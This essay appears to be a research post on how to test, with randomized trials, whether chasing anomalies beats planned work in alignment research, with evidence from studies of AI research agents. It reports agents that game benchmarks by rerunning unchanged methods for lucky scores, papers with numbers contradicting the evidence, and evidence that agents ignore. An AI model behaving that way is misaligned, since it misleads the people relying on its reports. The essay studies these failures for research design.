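Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In the first half of the year, the team tried to improve the method's scores on measures such as how well the features could reconstruct the original activity. Nanda calls those measures "pretty mediocre" and says he doesn't think he learned much in those months. Later the team tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks against simpler techniques. They were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but the simpler techniques did better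 when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

Finding this out took a lot of time. If five people (an invented team size) worked on the method for the first six months, they used 130 researcher-weeks, enough to chase 65 anomalies for two weeks each. Failed chases have a bad reputation partly because they look like distractions, but a planned agenda can use far more time before anyone asks whether it is working.

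Nanda's verdict also needs some care because he gave it in a talk explaining why his team had changed direction, when he already knew how the method had turned out. In early 2024, it may have been reasonable to think that better scores would lead to better tools. His team also learned from the work that the method is useful for looking for an explanation without knowing what it will be, and other researchers have benefited from using it this way. For example, the OpenAI group that studied emergent misalignment used sparse autoencoders to find what it called a "toxic persona" feature, which fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens.

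Some of the results of investigating a famous anomaly therefore depended on tools from a planned research agenda that had disappointed one of its leading practitioners. Here too, the two practices relied on shared effort.

Nanda doesn't conclude that researchers should give up planning. His team now starts from problems it considers important for safety and sets aside limited time for curiosity. One disappointing agenda also doesn't show how planned alignment research does in general. His is easy to examine because he discussed it in public. As of 2023, the field had no common record of which agendas researchers had abandoned or why, so some failed agendas are probably as hard to find as failed attempts to chase anomalies.

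### What the record can support

Emergent misalignment shows that chasing an anomaly in alignment research can produce a major result and influence a leading developer within a year. The Inverse Scaling Prize is a good reason to check a surprising result on newer models before treating it as general, and Nanda's experience shows that having a plan doesn't guarantee useful work. These cases don't show how often chasing anomalies or following an agenda pays off.

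If what the field learned from emergent misalignment were worth 300 researcher-weeks of ordinary planned work, after subtracting the time the team spent on it and the value of what others would soon have found, that one success would make up for 150 failed chases of two weeks each. Chasing anomalies would then be a good use of alignment researchers' time if they had about 50 such failures for every success of this size, but not if they had 500. Everything researchers have published about these cases is compatible with either number, because nobody has counted the strange answers that other teams spent two weeks on and then forgot.

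## Designing a fair test

A laboratory could use its own work to test whether chasing anomalies is worthwhile. Its researchers would log anomalies as they appear, choose at random which ones to follow, and compare the results with those of planned work that took the same time. The procedure has six steps, each meant to remove a particular bias.

### Keeping an anomaly register

The first step is to keep an anomaly register. If Betley's team had kept one in the autumn of 2024, the entry for its strange model might have looked like this (the wording and the forecasts are invented):

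| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | The day of the test |
| Observation | A model trained on insecure code rates its own alignment much lower than the original model did |
| Expected result | About the same rating as the original model |
| Forecast of value | 5% chance of a paper of its own, otherwise a footnote |
| Estimated cost | Two days for a first check, two weeks for an explanation |

The register reduces survivorship bias because the entry exists whether or not the anomaly leads anywhere. The forecast limits hindsight bias only if researchers write it promptly and cannot change it later. An entry written on Friday about something seen on Monday may include what the researcher learned on Wednesday. The software should therefore timestamp each entry and block later edits.

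The second step is to set a rule for what researchers log. Without a rule, they will log whatever seems interesting, and an outsider can't tell what they left out. One workable rule is to log any result outside the range the researcher wrote down before the experiment, and anything odd enough to make her repeat a measurement. This guards against retrorecognition, because an observation counts as an anomaly only if it met the rule on the day it was made.

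Trivial entries are the main danger. The astronomers whom Trickett and colleagues filmed would have made about 80 entries in an eight-hour day if they had kept such a log. Trivial entries also distort the success rate. If five of a laboratory's 50 serious anomalies lead to a finding, the rate is 10%, but adding 450 odd contour lines lowers it to 1%. Researchers could log small oddities in a single line and put forward only those that seem worth at least two weeks of work. To check for missing entries, an outsider could read the raw output from a few randomly chosen days.

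### Drawing lots

In the third step, when researchers judge an anomaly worth chasing, someone outside the project draws lots to decide whether they chase it or continue their planned work. If a researcher chose for herself, she may chase an anomaly because it looks unusually good or because her project has stalled, and either reason would distort a comparison with the weeks when she kept to her plan. Drawing lots removes this selection bias by making the two groups of weeks alike on average. The comparison covers only anomalies that already looked promising, so it can't show whether researchers should chase the rest.

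Researchers may chase an anomaly in their spare time even when the draw assigns them to planned work. Suppose chasing succeeds 20% of the time and planned work 10%, and researchers secretly chase anomalies in a fifth of the periods assigned to planned work. The planned-work arm will then succeed 12% of the time, and the measured gap will shrink from ten percentage points to eight. Leaving those periods out would probably make the error worse, because the anomalies people can't resist may be the best ones. The laboratory should count every period in the arm the draw assigned it to, and ask researchers to record their spare-time work.

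Researchers may also keep their favourite anomalies off the register. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had a similar problem when it used random assignment to measure whether AI tools speed up programmers. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in its first trial admits to holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI, and large, open-ended tasks because they were harder to describe. In a later trial, METR (2026) found the selection so severe that the true speedup could be much higher among the developers and tasks left out, and it is now changing the design.

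A laboratory could let each researcher exempt one or two anomalies a year from the random draw, provided she registers them first, and report those separately. Alternatively, the draw could decide only whether a chase starts now or in six months. Researchers would accept a delay more easily than a ban, but the trial would then measure the value of chasing sooner, and only over those six months.

The fourth step gives both arms equal time. If the draw selects the anomaly, the researcher spends two weeks on it. Otherwise, she spends two weeks on the next piece of her plan, for which she has also written down a question and a forecast. This avoids comparing a one-week chase with a one-year project as if each were a single attempt.

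Equal time can still be unfair to either arm. Two weeks of a year-long project may produce nothing to score, and an anomaly chase that is going well after two weeks looks like a failure if it has to stop. The emergent misalignment team needed months to get from the first odd answers to a paper. Each arm could therefore have an equal reserve of extra weeks for its most promising work. The laboratory also has to decide beforehand how to divide a finished project's value among its two-week pieces, since the method can determine which arm looks better.

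### Scoring and reporting

In the fifth step, judges score each result at dates fixed in advance, such as six months, two years and five years after the work. They aren't told which arm a result came from, because people like stories of lucky accidents and a judge who knows the story may score the result higher.

Judges can tell that some results were unplanned even if nobody says so. If a team with a grant to study self-knowledge submits a paper on a model whose answers call for enslaving humans, the judges will guess that this wasn't the plan. An editor could put every result into the same format and cut the account of how it arose. The judges should also guess whether each result was planned. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

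Judges can also share blind spots. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes important tasks that lack clear standards of success, and that people and AI agents both miss systematic errors in these tasks. The trial should therefore count a finding as validated only if someone outside the laboratory has reproduced it.

A discovery's value may appear only after the last scoring date. A five-year trial would have recorded Mendel's work on heredity as a failure. If chasing anomalies produces more of these late successes than planned work does, the trial will underestimate its value. Adding later scoring dates helps, but the results may then come too late to help the trial's funders.

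The sixth step is to report every entry, including chases that traced the anomaly to a bug, anomalies not selected in the draw, and abandoned attempts. This keeps survivorship bias out of the published results. Laboratories may want to withhold entries that reveal unpublished work or commercial secrets. They could publish the number of withheld entries now and release the entries later.

### The closest existing trial

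*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports a trial with many of these features, though it tested whether research ideas from a language model lead to better work than ideas from human experts. Each participant chose a topic in language processing and received an idea at random, without learning its source. They had three months to carry it out and write a short paper. Fifty-eight expert reviewers, who didn't know the source either, then scored the papers.

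Of the 66 people who joined, 43 finished, spending an average of 103 hours each. Their work totaled about 110 forty-hour weeks and, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus each, cost roughly $114,000 in pay. One dropout had received an idea too vague to carry out, and the others left for personal reasons.

Even so, the trial was too small to show a reliable difference between the two groups' final scores. Papers based on human ideas averaged 3.97 out of 10 overall, compared with 3.41 for those based on the model's ideas, but the difference was not statistically significant when the analysis used one score per project. It became significant when Si and colleagues treated all 181 reviews as independent. That analysis is less trustworthy, because four reviews of the same paper still test only one idea. A laboratory would make a similar mistake if it counted four papers from chasing one anomaly as four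 successes.

Reviewers had also scored the ideas before anyone carried them out, and comparing those scores with the later ones gave a clear result. The average overall score fell by 1.98 points for the model's ideas but only 0.63 for the human ones. Measuring the change in each idea's score removes much of the variation between ideas. A trial of anomalies could compare each result with the forecast in the register. This might show with far fewer attempts whether chases fall short of their forecasts more often than plans do. It would not show which produces more, since a practice can fall short of a high forecast and still produce more than the other.

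### How many attempts a test needs

The simplest version of the test compares the share of attempts in each arm that lead to a validated finding. Suppose the true rates are 10% and 20%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists (the 5% level). The number of attempts needed in each arm is then approximately

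n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For rates of 10% and 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 196 attempts per arm. With about 200 attempts in each of the two arms and two weeks for each attempt, the trial takes 800 researcher-weeks, or 40 weeks from each of 20 people. Detecting smaller or rarer effects takes far more attempts.

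| True success rates | Attempts in each arm | Total researcher-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | About 60 | 240 |
| 10% and 20% | About 200 | 800 |
| 5% and 10% | About 430 | 1,700 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,300 | 9,300 |

These figures assume that everyone follows the draw. If researchers secretly chase anomalies in a fifth of the planned periods, as in the earlier example, the test needs about 325 attempts instead of 200. Few alignment teams could manage even 200 on their own, so several laboratories would have to share one set of rules and combine their registers.

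The trial's 200 chases would probably still not include a rare, large success of the kind that comes once in 1,000. If they did, a comparison of success rates would count it the same as a minor finding, while an average of the judges' scores would depend mostly on that one chase. The trial can settle which practice produces more ordinary findings, but someone who expects most of the value to come from one chase in 1,000 could reasonably remain unconvinced.

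### An existing time-box

Nanda says his team already limits its exploration. The researchers start in a setting they expect to be fruitful, such as transcripts from the training of Google's Gemini 3 model, which contain a lot of strange behaviour. They follow their curiosity and review their progress after about two weeks, a target he calls aggressive. They then look for an objective task that could show whether they have found something true and useful. If they have not, they try another approach to the problem or work on something else.

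A time-box is a limit set in advance on how long a chase can run before a review. It limits the time lost to most failures and forces a decision on a known date, when a researcher might otherwise continue because she has already put so much work in. Nanda says this approach has worked best in his experience, which is a good reason to try it.

His experience can't show how the approach compares with planned work, because there was no comparison group of researchers who had equally promising leads but kept to a plan. He also doesn't list the leads that the team dropped at the two-week review. The researchers pick the objective task after seeing what their curiosity turned up, so they may choose one that the finding is likely to pass. Naming the task in the first few days would reduce that risk, though they may not yet understand what they have found. Some of the credit also belongs to choosing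 a good setting, which is a planning decision.

To test whether the two-week limit is too strict, the team could pick 30 chases at random from those that failed the review and give each two more weeks. If none led anywhere, the success rate of such extensions would probably be below 10%.

### Cheaper designs

A laboratory could keep the register without drawing lots, and each entry would take a few minutes. After a year it would know how many anomalies its researchers had chased, how long they had spent and how good their forecasts were. These records would give the yield of chasing anomalies, failures included. They would not show what planned work would have produced in the same weeks, because researchers would still choose when to chase. Logging planned work too and comparing attempts with similar forecasts would help, but couldn't account for every reason a researcher left her plan.

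A funder could also study past work by picking 100 projects at random from a list made before the results were known, such as its grants or a laboratory's computing jobs, then reading the notebooks and interviewing the researchers. The list would include projects that failed. If ten of the 100 contained a successful chase, the true share would probably be between about 5% and 18%. Interviews bring back hindsight bias, so the reviewer should read the notebook first and rely on the researchers' memories only for what it leaves out. The study would probably miss many short chases, because they leave few notes and few people remember them.

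Comparing grant plans with outputs is the easiest design to carry out because the records already exist. Aslan and colleagues did this for NIH grants, but they could detect only changes of topic. A funder could learn more by including grants that led to no papers and asking all grantees each year what they had put off and why. Grantees might hesitate to tell a funder that they had departed from the plan it paid for.

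The register is the best place to start, because a laboratory can begin drawing lots later but can't recover anomalies that nobody wrote down.

### What the logs of AI agents can show

AI research agents are programs, built on language models, that plan and run experiments with little human help. Software can save every command they issue and every result they receive, including those from leads they drop.

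In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

According to the logs, the agents gave up on their leads early. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents often dismissed reasonable hypotheses after tests too small to rule them out. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

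In one case from the logs, a check on a second model seemed to reverse an agent's negative finding, so the agent examined the statistics and found an error. A human team would probably have left this chase out of its paper, and might not have remembered it a year later.

The study is limited as a fair test because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also withheld the detailed logs for one of the two papers because the original was not yet public. But they point out that blind peer review has a survivorship problem, since a developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce only those that are accepted.

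Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, kept a more complete record of attempts. Their agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known problems in language models, such as deception. Before each attempt, the agent had to describe its method without any results, and the system froze the description so nobody could rewrite it later. The record covers all 1,601 methods, including the failures.

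Knowing the number of attempts lets researchers correct for luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best method for a given problem looks better than it is, because it is picked as the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations of noise above the average. Chen and colleagues also classed 39 of the methods as cheating, and in 26 of these cases the agent had rerun an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise alone.

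The study also compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found similar performance. With groups this small, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage. Every agent was trying to raise fixed benchmark scores, not chasing anomalies, and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), 98% of the methods used the same basic approach.

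Cost is a strong argument for experimenting on agents. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, 800 forty-hour weeks would cost $4.8 million with people and $128,000 with agents, excluding the cost of computing for the experiments. An hour of an agent's work may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's.

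Agents also allow a comparison that is impossible with people. An experimenter could stop an agent when an anomaly appears, copy it along with its memory, and have one copy investigate while the other continues with the plan. Zhang and Li (2026) ran a related test in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, giving the same agents biological data in which the evidence for the answer was intact, missing or reversed. Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. They gave the right answer and also responded to both changes in the evidence only 41% of the time. In one run, an agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the data and named that gene as the answer anyway.

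Logs let an observer find anomalies that an agent never mentioned, whereas in a human laboratory an observer can usually count only the anomalies that somebody points out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs that had gone wrong and found that in 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the agents' mistake before the problem became visible. The agents acted on that evidence in seven of the 68 runs, and in 41 they received it but never mentioned it.

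A full log isn't enough to make a usable register. The software that runs the agent should write the register, because the agent can't be trusted to do it. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Of the 135 papers the agents wrote, 114 failed an integrity check, and 85 contained numbers that contradicted the evidence. The tasks required records such as a timestamped plan written before the evaluation, but 128 of the submissions had inadequate files or records.

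The log also needs a structure that makes changes of plan easy to find. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), auditing agents checked claims more accurately against DiscoveryAgent's structured records than against other systems' logs. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) describes a record that could link a new plan to the old one, to the failed experiment and its review, and to any human instruction that changed the priorities. A reviewer could then see whether an anomaly had caused the change.

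### Whether results about agents apply to people

Agents seem to treat unexpected evidence differently from human scientists. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 agent runs. The agent gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68% of the runs, and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. Dunbar's molecular biologists followed up 69% of their unexpected results. These percentages overstate the contrast, because one lapse could put a whole run into the 68%, whereas the biologists' figure is a share of individual results. The agents also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

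*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) tested agents' reactions to anomalies by planting false results at random in simulated neuroscience projects. When models saw the false results in isolation, many did no better than chance at judging whether they were valid. In the middle of a long project, the share of false results that led an agent to repeat the study could be even lower. This repeat rate measures action as well as noticing, since an agent might doubt a result and carry on. Planting anomalies is useful because the experimenter knows the truth about each one. Adding genuine anomalies to the false ones would show whether agents can choose which to chase.

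A low yield from agents could mean that they chase anomalies badly, rather than that chasing them is a bad use of time. A high yield wouldn't easily transfer to human researchers either, because an agent may check in minutes an oddity that would take a person two days. Two hundred runs of the same model are also more like 200 attempts by one researcher than one attempt each by 200 researchers.

Models also change quickly. In Lee and colleagues' integrity check, Claude Opus 4.8 passed for none of its 15 papers, while OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra passed for 11. A finding about how well one model chases anomalies may not hold for its successor, let alone for people.

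Agents are still a good way to test the procedure before 20 people commit 40 weeks each. They could expose a rule that lets in too many trivial entries, or a report format that reveals which results came from chases. A laboratory could also give agents the anomalies that were not selected in the draw, and keep the results from its staff until the judges had finished. Any success would show that the laboratory had passed over something valuable, but a failure would be much weaker evidence that an anomaly was worthless, because the agent might have given up too soon.
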